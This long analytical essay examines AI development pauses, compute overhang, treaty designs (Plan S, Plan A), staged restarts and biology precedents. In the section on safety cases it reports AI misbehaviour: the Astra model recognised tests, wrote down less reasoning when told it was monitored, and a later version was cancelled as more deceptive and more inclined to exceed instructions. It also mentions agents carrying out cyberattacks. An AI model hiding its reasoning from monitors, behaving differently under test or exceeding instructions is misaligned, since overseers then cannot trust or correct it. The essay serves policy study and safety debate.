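A jump reduces state hazard, since the fast developer spends a quarter as long at each level above the starting point. If all risk were of this kind, a leap would skip the dangerous years in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which a leap equal to ten years of growth raises humanity's chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. A reader in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that an earlier model by Aschenbrenner made an instant leap to the end of all growth almost perfectly safe,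 while the reader expected it to be very risky. The model left out step hazard, the obvious danger of such a leap.

Even with state hazard alone, the result holds only if everything that affects safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while protections improve only with time. Humanity may survive if technology grows slowly, because the total risk is then finite, but catastrophe is certain in the long run if technology advances too fast for the protections to keep up. The jump after a collapse could easily be uneven in this way, since chips can accumulate during a pause whether or not laws, inspections and defences improve.

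### A one-year pause in Gan's scenario

Gan calculates how a pause changes the total chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In the 18-month scenario described earlier, that chance is 75% at full speed. If the lab instead pauses for the first 12 months, its compute grows in the meantime. It then puts the usual half of that compute into capability research, so its capabilities advance faster than they would have without the pause.

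Waiting adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard, because the lab keeps using its existing model for another year. The faster progress afterward removes 0.201, because the lab spends less time with each of the more dangerous models that follow. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls by almost five percentage points, to about 70%. If the pause begins later, the faster progress removes about the same amount of hazard, but waiting adds more because the lab already has a more dangerous model. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe.

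On these numbers, a faster restart makes the world safer, contrary to the objection's assumption. But the calculation assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, and Gan says a faster catch-up could add risk if step hazard rose more steeply. The next table extends his formula to a longer pause and to a hazard that rises with the square of speed, scaled to give the same 75% without a pause.

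| Pause at the start | Step hazard proportional to speed | Step hazard rising with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| One year | 70% | 78% |
| Three years | 62% | 95% |

For the one-year pause, the two effects cancel if step hazard rises with speed to the power of about 1.6. The result depends far more on this unknown exponent after a longer pause, because more chips accumulate and the restart is faster. If chips accumulated more slowly than fourfold a year, the restart would be slower and the columns would differ less.

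The scenario's numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project's judgement and notes much lower estimates elsewhere. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. The equal split between state and step hazard is Gan's own assumption. He also counts danger only until AI beats top experts, reasoning that an AI still under control at that point might help make its successors safe. This cutoff favours fast progress because the developer reaches the assumed safety sooner.

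### What people learn from gradual progress

The strongest argument for gradual progress is that people learn from weaker systems while mistakes are still correctable. If one generation of models deceives its testers, researchers can look for the cause before training the next. Stein-Perlman therefore treats the usefulness of powerful models for alignment research as a crux. If they help a lot, a developer who passes through each level of capability in days loses much of that help.

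Gradual progress also keeps the last well-understood system close to the next one. Suppose a failure becomes uncorrectable at a capability level of 100. A developer advancing five points at a time will have studied a system at 95 before reaching that level. If a developer instead freezes at 60 and then races ahead, it may still build the intermediate systems, but nobody will have studied any system above 60 for long.

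Institutions also need time. Stein-Perlman expects smoother progress to help governments, standard-setters and auditors, and asks whether it would also help society cope with the problems that weaker AI causes. Defenders can use each generation of models to repair weaknesses before attackers get stronger ones, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing did with critical software. If several generations arrived in the time one usually takes, defenders might still be repairing the flaws found with the first.

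Smaller failures can serve as warnings, as the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents did in 2026. A halt that prevented such incidents would also prevent people from learning from them. If capabilities then jumped, the first serious incident might involve a much more capable system.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against non-proliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, on the grounds that it makes shocks more sudden. People can adapt to a capability that spreads gradually because they meet weak forms of it first. If a government confines it to a few places, most people meet it only once the confinement fails, when it is already strong. This argument is convincing for dangers that can occur on a small scale, such as fraud or ordinary cyberattacks, but less so for a danger whose first instance could be fatal, because people can't adapt to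 that through exposure.

Stein-Perlman thinks safety researchers could get most of the benefit of this learning if labs shared unreleased models with them. He thinks society seems to need widespread use to prepare, although alarming demonstrations might achieve part of this. A regime that stopped training but let people keep using existing models would therefore still give society time to adapt to those models.

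### Research during the pause

Defenders of a halt can reply that safety research continues while capability stands still. In the comparison above, the steady developer reaches the halfway point in capability after 12 months, and the developer who waits reaches it after 21. If a month of safety research is equally productive whatever AI is available, the developer who waits has done nine more months of it at that point. That developer would be ahead on safety research at every capability level until the last, where the two are equal, so the jump would be the safer route.

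The opposite happens if researchers can learn only from advanced systems. If the productivity of safety research is zero at the starting level and rises in proportion to capability, researchers learn nothing during the wait. A developer who then advances four times as fast has a quarter as much safety knowledge at every level as it would have had at the slower pace. The fifth premise therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from a frozen system.

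Gan's scenario assumes that safety researchers can learn a lot. If the lab pauses capability research for 12 months at the start, moves that compute into safety, and then follows the original development path at its original pace, the risk falls from 75% to 15%. If it instead restarts with half of its growing compute in capability research, it progresses faster and the risk is about 20%. If the hazard of each step rises with the square of speed, the same formula gives about 24%. In this scenario, the fast restart adds five to nine percentage points of risk, much less than the 60 points the pause removes.

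The size of that gain depends on a guess about the productivity of safety research, which Gan says nobody has measured. He sets it to match another judgement of the AI Futures Project, that a good regulatory regime could cut the risk to about 40%. He also assumes that all the knowledge still works on stronger models. If half of it is lost by the end of the climb, the pause with the slow restart leaves a risk of about 31%, twice as high as before. Some of the protection might never exist, because a government may call a halt without funding the research.

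Another reply is that gradual progress also ends in a first critical attempt. However small the steps, somebody eventually builds a system whose failure nobody could correct, and nobody can fully rehearse that step. A system that behaves well while its developers can shut it down might behave differently once they can't, so lessons from earlier systems may fail at that point.

The possibility that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over is a good reason not to treat gradual progress as safe, but a much weaker reason to think a jump is no worse. If lessons from a system at 95 might not apply at 100, lessons from a frozen system at 60 are even less likely to apply. The argument is stronger if the critical system differs so completely from everything before it that neither route teaches anything useful, because then neither has an advantage in learning.

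### Time near dangerous capability

Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable for safety when AI is close to being very dangerous. Researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous systems look like. People may also understand the strategic situation better, and governments may be more willing to act. A jump after an early halt shortens this period. In Gan's scenario, a three-year pause at the start would cut the time a lab spends in the upper half of the capability range from three months to about 24 days, if compute quadrupled every year and the lab used its usual share for research.

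Gan's calculations seem at first to contradict Stein-Perlman. If safety research is equally productive throughout, an extra month helps most at the start, when it reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit then shrinks, and from month 15.9 an extra month adds risk. This is because safety knowledge gained later has less remaining development to make safer, and staying at the same capability level becomes more dangerous. At the end of the full-speed path, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, which would mean a 45% chance of catastrophe within one month.

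The best time to pause is later if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge from early models loses its value. The table shows where Gan finds it best to start a 12-month pause with safety research and a slow restart.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives the whole climb | Best start for the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | month 0 |
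| Three times as high | All | month 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | month 2.1 |
| Three times as high | Half | month 9.2 |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both conditions hold. Even then, pausing at month 9.2 instead of at the start lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. The threefold increase is an assumption, though, and researchers might learn far more than that from a system close to the dangerous level.

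The two views are compatible if developers can hold a dangerous system safely while they study it. Gan's high state hazard applies to models in general use. A developer who kept a near-critical model on an isolated network, with few users and close monitoring, might face a much lower monthly risk. More time near the end would then be as valuable as Stein-Perlman suggests. If the model were dangerous just to run, pausing at that level for long would be one of the worst options.

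An early halt like Plan S accumulates little state hazard, but researchers would be studying weaker systems, and if the regime collapsed, developers could rush through the levels where they most need time. Plan A stops when AI matches top experts, so alignment researchers would spend years with systems close to the critical level. Gan's scenario can't show whether those years would be safe, because it assumes that the danger ends at about the level where Plan A's pause begins.

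### When several developers jump together

So far the comparison has involved one developer. Gan models two rival countries, and a full-speed race between them carries an 80% risk. A 24-month pause in which both continue safety research cuts this to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. If it can't, and both countries finish, the risk is 79%. The follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate, so the leader's preparation does little to reduce the danger from the follower's own capability gains.

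How the risks combine also depends on what kind of safety work prevents them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish measures that cover every experiment at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, from those that each laboratory needs separately, such as safety equipment. Like wastewater monitoring, a published method for detecting deception in AI models could protect every developer in a race, although each would have to use it. But each developer would need its own skilled people to supervise a training run. If about six developers restarted at once, as might happen in the year after a collapse, they would compete for those people.

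A simultaneous restart also keeps developers from learning from whoever goes first. Suppose six developers each make a critical attempt with a 5% risk of uncorrectable failure. If they all act at once, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. If they act one after another, and each learns enough from the previous success to face half the previous developer's risk, the chance is about 10%. Real attempts after a collapse would probably be months apart, and rivals might not share what they learned. But a crowded race leaves less time for lessons to spread, even among developers willing to share them, so the premise is more convincing for several developers than for one.

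However, more compute for each developer may not always make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Firms expect to gain from building it up to a critical market size, beyond which they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The same stock of chips could therefore make each success more dangerous in one market and less dangerous in another, depending on how firms divide the extra resources between speed and safety.

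## Limiting what builds up while the regime holds

Nobody can guarantee that a regime will end in an orderly way, but its designers can influence how much overhang has built up if it collapses. That overhang may consist of installed chips, money available to buy more, untried algorithms, or unused potential in existing models. No single measure reduces all of these, and some limits that make a regime safer while it lasts also increase the overhang.

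### Limits on chips and data centres

The most direct measure is to let fewer chips accumulate. Under Plan S, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could jointly cap how many AI chips the world makes each year. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but not to stockpile chips that a country could use after withdrawing. The earlier figures imply that if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, freezing the stock of chips for three years would cut growth in effective compute from about 590-fold to 27-fold.

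If the cap counted chips rather than computing power, it would loosen over time, because newer chips do more calculation. Plan S therefore also bans research into more efficient AI chips.

Factories matter more than AI chips in the long run because they can keep producing for much longer than the few years a chip typically lasts. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join the treaty, build a chip industry and then leave. Their draft normally lets members sell each other chips, but requires American and Chinese consent for any sale of chip-making equipment. Even so, a factory that had been running below capacity could increase production after a collapse, though the extra chips would come too late to affect the first few weeks.

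Inspectors could check AI chip production fairly easily because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants make most AI chips. China's growing chip industry would need separate monitoring.

Limits on new data centres would slow the growth of installed compute, but companies might store new chips in warehouses unless production fell too. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

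The most drastic option is to destroy existing chips and the industry that makes them. A defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this option because they think inspectors can monitor the chips, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They concede they may have struck the wrong balance.

### The compute reallocation proposal

Companies could also keep their chips but use them differently. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute and then move most of it away from research that makes AI more capable.

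To make the disclosure, a company would first log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. Finally, it would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. Without the audit, a company could follow the rules on some of its chips and hide what it did with the rest.

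Larsen and Dean illustrate the shift with an example company, using rounded figures that stop slightly short of the 15% cap they have in mind.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, compared with the two or three days Lifland attributes to Anthropic's six-week postponement. They still think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to put Plan A or Plan S in place. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

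The hardest part of the cap is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They also include the part of customer service that feeds back into training, such as training a model on customers' conversations. This broad definition makes the cap harder to evade, but it would also restrict some safety research. Idle chips are another possible loophole, since they include new equipment that a company has not yet started using.

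Inspectors should at least be able to check compute totals. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things they could verify now or in the near future.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a more conditional version. It would encourage companies to move compute and staff towards serving customers and developing new applications, but only once their automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

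### Why the chips remain available

Reallocation mainly slows the build-up of untried algorithms, because researchers can run fewer experiments. In Gan's model, where the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of compute would roughly halve its pace at first. But the chips remain in place, and those that serve customers still count towards the overhang.

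If the agreement collapsed, the example company could go back to using 64% of its compute for capabilities research, about 4.3 times as much as under the cap. By the same square-root rule, its research would go about twice as fast. It could gain more by also cutting off its customers. The switch might take only days or weeks, since nobody would have to build anything.

A percentage cap also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If the example company's compute quadrupled in a year, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as it used for capabilities research before the cap. If its compute grew 1.4-fold a year, capabilities research would take more than four years to get back to its old amount. Selling more AI services could give companies more money to buy chips. To keep the overhang small, a regime would therefore need to combine reallocation with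 a limit on total compute, or lower the percentage as the total grew.

Connecting the chips with slow network cables could make reallocation harder to reverse. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could keep chips useful for customers but unsuitable for training. A defector would have to replace the cables first, which inspectors might notice. This would help less under Plan A, because its expert-level AIs could do research while running over slow links. Inspectors would then have to check what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

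If inspectors can't verify how the chips are used, the last resort is to switch them off. This would be worse in some ways, because the chips would produce neither safety research nor income, and a defector could still switch them back on.

### Training limits that fall over time

A fixed limit on training compute restricts capability less as algorithms improve, so Plan S lets its technical body lower the limit. In urgent cases, the head of that body can lower it immediately for 30 days before the United States and China have to approve the change. The body would test newly trained models to see how much capability developers could get from a given amount of compute.

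To keep the permitted capability constant, the body would have to divide the limit by each year's algorithmic progress. It would also have to reduce the number of chips people can own without monitoring, since the same progress makes small clusters more powerful. The table starts from the treaty's limits of 10^24 FLOP and 16 H100s.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Training limit after three years | Unmonitored H100s after three years |
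|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 |
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | less than one |

At the historical rate of threefold progress, a single H100 would reach the limit after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

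Falling limits make the regime safer while it lasts, but they do not shrink the overhang. Under a fixed limit, developers use some of the new methods, so their actual capability rises along with the capability they could reach. If the limit falls, their actual capability stays the same while the capability they could reach keeps rising. Plan S also limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10^23 FLOP, which leaves some of their potential unused.

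### Restricting research

If the research ban in Plan S worked, it would avoid most of this tightening. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as methods for training across many scattered sites. Medical, industrial and other specialised AI research could continue.

Scher and colleagues support the ban because they worry about sudden advances as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at the historical rate. Another advance of that size could leave a regime's limits too loose, even if it tightened them by a planned amount each year. Researchers might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far less compute.

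Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also look for banned methods in the code for medium-sized training runs, which may use only techniques on an approved list. Code checks would show whether a developer was using a new method in declared runs, but not whether somebody had discovered one and kept it secret.

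How intrusive this would be depends on how many people governments have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the technical basics. Interviewing a few thousand specialists seems feasible, but governments would have to watch far more if better algorithms or AI assistants let many more people do dangerous research.

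Carlsmith fears the surveillance that would come from trying to rule out secret research in rival states. He thinks it would be much worse than what compute limits require, even if AI tools protected some privacy, because it could help a government become authoritarian. He is fairly optimistic that a government could enforce a research ban at home, because a law backed by serious enforcement would deter most people.

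Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers their treaty creates, including the power to track researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral oversight, and argue that unrestricted development is the greater threat to freedom because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. That argument supports halting development over racing, but it doesn't show that a halt requires surveillance of research.

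Compute limits alone would need much less surveillance. Carlsmith suggests making them stricter as algorithms improve. He guesses that they could hold for at least a few years, which he thinks would be the most valuable years for safety research, but Barnett thinks governments would need some research limits after only a few months.

This disagreement may come partly from different assumptions about the rate of algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If the treaty's 16-chip limit started with no safety margin, it would have to fall to a single chip within about eight months at the highest rate and two and a half years at the lowest. The highest estimate is a catch-up rate, which is probably too fast once the frontier has stopped. This makes Carlsmith's estimate more plausible, provided AI systems do not speed up the research.

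But even if compute limits hold for three years, untried algorithms would keep accumulating. Carlsmith adds that if countries keep racing to improve algorithms in secret, their progress limits how long the regime can last, and members who expect this may defect early.

A research ban could still reduce the overhang without intrusive surveillance, although a government would need extensive surveillance to be confident that nobody was cheating. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. If that slowed progress from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would improve about 3.4-fold over three years instead of 27-fold. However, any secret programme would then have better methods than everyone else.

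### Data centres that a rival can disable

A regime could also accept a large stock of chips but make it easy to stop a defector from using them. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres where others could attack them if cooperation broke down. Plan S gathers chips into monitored facilities partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary. It does not require the facilities to be far from cities, because Scher and colleagues think countries could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby.

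This would reduce the number of chips a defector could use, but the defector would keep the methods it had learned. It would be cheap while the agreement held, and satellites could confirm where the large sites were. In a crisis, though, vulnerable data centres might tempt a country to strike first. Carlsmith warns that attacks on AI projects could lead to war between great powers. The measure would also do little if several governments abandoned the regime together, since they might not want to attack each other.

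Remote off switches would be less violent, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop to the point where competent governments could not secretly defeat them. Plan S would also give its Executive Council the power to switch chips off, but either the United States or China could block a decision to disable its own chips. The switches would work against those two countries only if each could disable the other's chips without its permission.

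### Small overhang or useful compute

Fewer chips mean a smaller jump in capabilities after a collapse, but also less compute for safety research. Carlsmith thinks this research will need a lot of compute, because human researchers are too few and too slow and AI systems will have to do much of the work. Scher and colleagues expect the loss of compute to hurt safety research less. They doubt that early human-level AIs could solve the alignment problem quickly, and think those AIs might be misaligned or hard to control.

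A larger share of the remaining compute could protect safety research. Suppose a regime cut the example company's chips to a quarter after the reallocation. The company could do as much safety work as before by raising the share for other research from 11% to 44%. But even if it ended capabilities research, it would have only about a fifth as much compute for customers as before.

That loss could make the regime less stable, because the benefits of AI give countries a reason to stay. Under Plan S, only members may own and make large numbers of AI chips. Barnett also thinks restraint would be easier to sustain politically if people could keep using existing AI. But he warns that governments will find it harder to restrain further development as society depends more on AI and AI companies grow richer. Moving compute to customers could therefore make a regime more attractive at first but harder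 to maintain later.

Limiting growth in the stock of chips is probably a better trade-off than scrapping existing ones. If the stock would otherwise grow 2.8-fold a year, freezing it for three years leaves about 22 times less compute than without the freeze, and current users lose nothing. Scrapping three quarters of the frozen stock would reduce compute only another fourfold, and current users would lose three quarters of what they have. The argument for scrapping chips is stronger if the existing stock is already enough for a defector to make a critical attempt within weeks.

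## Winding a regime down on purpose

Limits on chips and research can shrink an overhang, but some of it would remain whenever governments ended the regime, so a wind-down has to let developers use it up gradually. One design is a ceiling on AI development that rises in steps. Each step depends on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. The authority in charge would keep the power to hold or lower the ceiling if new models behaved badly.

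### How long a staged exit takes

Suppose a three-year pause leaves a 420-fold overhang in effective compute, as in the earlier middle case. That is about 8.7 doublings, so a ceiling on effective compute that doubles every three months would use up the overhang in about 26 months, provided the stock of chips and methods stays fixed.

If the stock instead keeps growing 7.5-fold a year, as it did during the pause, it doubles 2.9 times a year while the ceiling doubles four times. The gap then closes by only 1.1 doublings a year, and the exit takes about eight years. In general,

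years to close the gap = log₂(overhang) / (ceiling's doublings a year − stock's doublings a year)

| Yearly growth of the stock | Ceiling rises 16-fold a year | Ceiling rises 7.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.5-fold (no new chips, slowed research) | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 3-fold (no new chips, historical algorithmic progress) | 3.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 4.2-fold (the same, with chips growing 1.4-fold) | 4.5 years | 10.4 years |
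| 7.5-fold (as during the pause) | 8.0 years | never |

Doubling every three months is a 16-fold increase each year, faster than AI would have advanced in this example without a pause. The last column uses that no-pause rate. At that rate, a three-year pause takes another three years to unwind even if nothing more accumulates, and the unwinding never ends if the stock keeps growing as before. Limits on chip production, and on research if the regime has them, should therefore be among the last lifted. Companies will presumably want the opposite order, so that they have the hardware ready for each step.

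A pause also delays the exit less when the stock grows slowly. If a safety case fails and the authority holds the ceiling for six months, the gap widens in the meantime. The exit then finishes about 10 months late if the stock grows 3-fold a year, and about 22 months late if it grows 7.5-fold. If the regime collapsed a year into the faster exit, the remaining overhang would be 26-fold with a fixed stock but nearly 200-fold with a stock growing 7.5-fold a year.

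As with Plan S's training limit, the authority would have to correct for better algorithms. If methods improve threefold a year, doubling the permitted FLOP every three months raises the effective ceiling 48-fold a year. To keep the increase to 16-fold, the authority should double the permitted FLOP only about every five months.

### Approval at every level

Carlsmith prefers to require approval at every level of capability. The limits keep applying as AI advances, and developers move to the next stage only after meeting that stage's safety standard. He thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress on alignment before the race resumes unaltered. If unapproved projects are catching up, the authority might reasonably accept a weaker safety case for the next approved model, because waiting for more certainty becomes more dangerous.

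Within one country, this would look like ordinary regulation. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and manufacturers keep competing. An AI company could likewise disclose its methods in confidence to a regulator that has no AI project of its own.

Rival countries have no such neutral party. To judge an American safety case, an international body might need to see how the model was trained. If some of its staff came from China, or secretly worked for China, the US government would assume that the methods had leaked. Any secret project could use leaked methods on unmonitored chips, so the approval process could shorten the time the regime lasts.

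Carlsmith sees several ways around this, all with drawbacks. The countries could share their methods freely, but the leader would give up its algorithmic lead and could regret it if cooperation broke down. They could stop without any procedure for resuming, which he considers a serious flaw. One coalition could impose limits on its rivals without letting them judge its own models, but this would concentrate power. He also mentions more neutral evaluators and AI-assisted evaluation. For example, an AI reviewer might read the secret material inside the developer's own building and report only a verdict. Both governments would still have to trust the reviewer, so the original problem would remain on a smaller scale.

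It is also hard to decide how safe AI development must be before a halt is lifted. Barnett and Scher would wait until humanity has "justified confidence" that development will not cause a catastrophe, which they think could take decades. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof, because people go on dying and other dangers continue while the world waits. He puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe not caused by AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks each year of delay could easily achieve this for years, though maybe not for decades.

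That rule assumes an ideal regime that can start and stop without side effects. In a real one, a growing overhang adds to the downside of each year's delay, so waiting stops being worthwhile sooner. Freezing the stock would let governments wait longer for a good safety case.

### Safety cases in 2026

At present, a safety case would be hard to judge. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety. When the testers told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

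Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI has since published a proposal for safety cases that cover the training of new models, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI also cancelled the next version of Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. The company hopes to retry that step by training later models from the same base, which is roughly what an authority would want after a failed safety case. But OpenAI judged its own model, and a standards body run by three developers would not be neutral either.

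OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was a small example of a graded restart. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company stopped one kind of training on models it meant to deploy for two weeks while hardening its research environments and extending its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Two weeks is too short to show how developers would behave after years of accumulation.

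### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice paused a line of research and then restarted it under new rules. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some of the experiments would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and recommended resuming most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

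The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. They still prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous. As researchers gained experience without serious accidents, NIH relaxed the rules in stages from the end of the 1970s.

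The second pause covered gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding such work. The pause at first affected 21 projects, about half of which NIH later exempted. In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and began reviewing each risky proposal before funding it. By early 2019, reviewers had let two bird flu projects go ahead. President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025.

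Neither restart produced a sudden jump. In both cases review replaced the prohibition, so the limits never all lapsed at once. The Asilomar rules are the closer model for a rising ceiling, because they allowed lower-risk experiments first and loosened as scientists learned more. However, recombinant DNA turned out less dangerous than its discoverers had feared. Each step in AI produces a more capable system than the last, so the rules might have to become stricter as the ceiling rises.

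The biologists' circumstances were also easier. Their pauses lasted seven months and a little over three years, and nothing comparable to a growing stock of AI chips was building up during them. NIH paid for much of the work, so it could enforce its rules by withholding grants. AI companies have other sources of money. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the Asilomar meeting with keeping research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks, but adds that scientific rivals may restrain themselves where commercial rivals rarely do.

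### Would governments ever lift a pause?

Matthew Barnett doubts that a long pause would end in this orderly way. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. One of his examples is Germany, which suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months in March 2011, after the Fukushima accident. The suspension became a complete phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023.

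Fear of a jump creates a loop in his argument, because each extension lets more compute build up and makes the next decision harder.

The loop needs a growing stock, so if governments freeze the chips and slow the research, the jump they fear stays about the same size and each review of the pause starts from roughly the same position as the last. A staged exit weakens the argument further, because officials would only have to approve one doubling at a time instead of the whole 420-fold increase. But in the bottom row of the table, a cautious authority that raised the ceiling 7.5-fold a year would never finish. Under those conditions, Barnett would be right even if every official wanted the pause to end.

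He also argues that, regardless of overhang, governments that demand proof that a new AI system is safe may wait decades, because a deceptive system might hide its intentions even under close examination. The trouble with Astra's tests gives this some support. Setting a standard in advance that developers can meet, as Carlsmith wants, would help, though officials could still raise it later.

The two biological pauses ended, but many countries have kept their bans on human cloning, so the historical record supports no general rule about whether pauses last. An AI pause between rivals might turn out worse than any of these. Governments could keep extending it because they feared a sudden jump in capabilities, until one of them left. By then the overhang would be larger than if they had begun a slow exit years earlier.

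The AI Futures Project seems to have a deliberate wind-down in mind when it discusses Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group as saying that the best versions of Plan S admit the deal will eventually end. They would stop frontier development first, spend several years planning, and then resume. The group thinks even a well-implemented Plan S could plausibly collapse into a new race within about a decade. Scher and colleagues propose phasing in their treaty. A government could also phase it out, but not simply by reversing the stages, because the early, looser ones were designed for a world without years of accumulated chips and methods.

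### Plan A's restart

Plan A contains two restarts. The later one follows the long pause that begins around 2035. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives more detail about the earlier one, which comes near the beginning of the deal. The United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs. Inspectors probably verify the stop by confirming that chips are only running finished models. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency.

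Besides publishing their algorithms, frontier companies must then give others access to their models. This openness is the first of Carlsmith's ways around the secrecy problem, since a reviewer can't leak methods that everyone already has. Planned Obsolescence describes the aim as giving both countries time to become confident in their systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners. The leader, however, loses some of its advantage. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that sharing algorithms and letting Chinese firms catch up are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

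Plan A keeps the model weights closed because a covert project could use published weights to start its own intelligence explosion. In the plan's default forecast, AI goes from beating top experts to superintelligence in only two months. Publishing the weights would also let anyone strip out the safeguards, as a thief could with stolen weights.

If the deal dissolves, Plan A relies on keeping the new chips out of both sides' reach. New Chinese data centres would stand in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could move in quickly. Each side would then destroy its own chips rather than let the other take them. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, supports building more data centres during the restart only if fast scaling brings large benefits and both verification and the mutual threat of destruction are reliable. Any of these three conditions could fail just when the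 deal came under strain.

Plan A is also less clear about who makes decisions than about what everyone can see. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes it as half a deal because it has no actual decision procedures. In the plan's own informal account, countries that dislike something in each other's research talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it. On that description, a new method would be allowed until they agreed to ban it, so development would continue while the two governments disagreed. Under a rising ceiling, disagreement would stop development, because the next step would be forbidden until somebody had shown it to be safe.

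### Opening up a single project

If the regime consists of one project, winding it down also means ending a monopoly. Carlsmith's main worry about many forms of international restraint is that they concentrate power, and he suggests independent oversight bodies, transparency requirements and clauses that make powers expire. These clauses should end the project's monopoly but leave the ceiling in place, so that the two don't lapse together.

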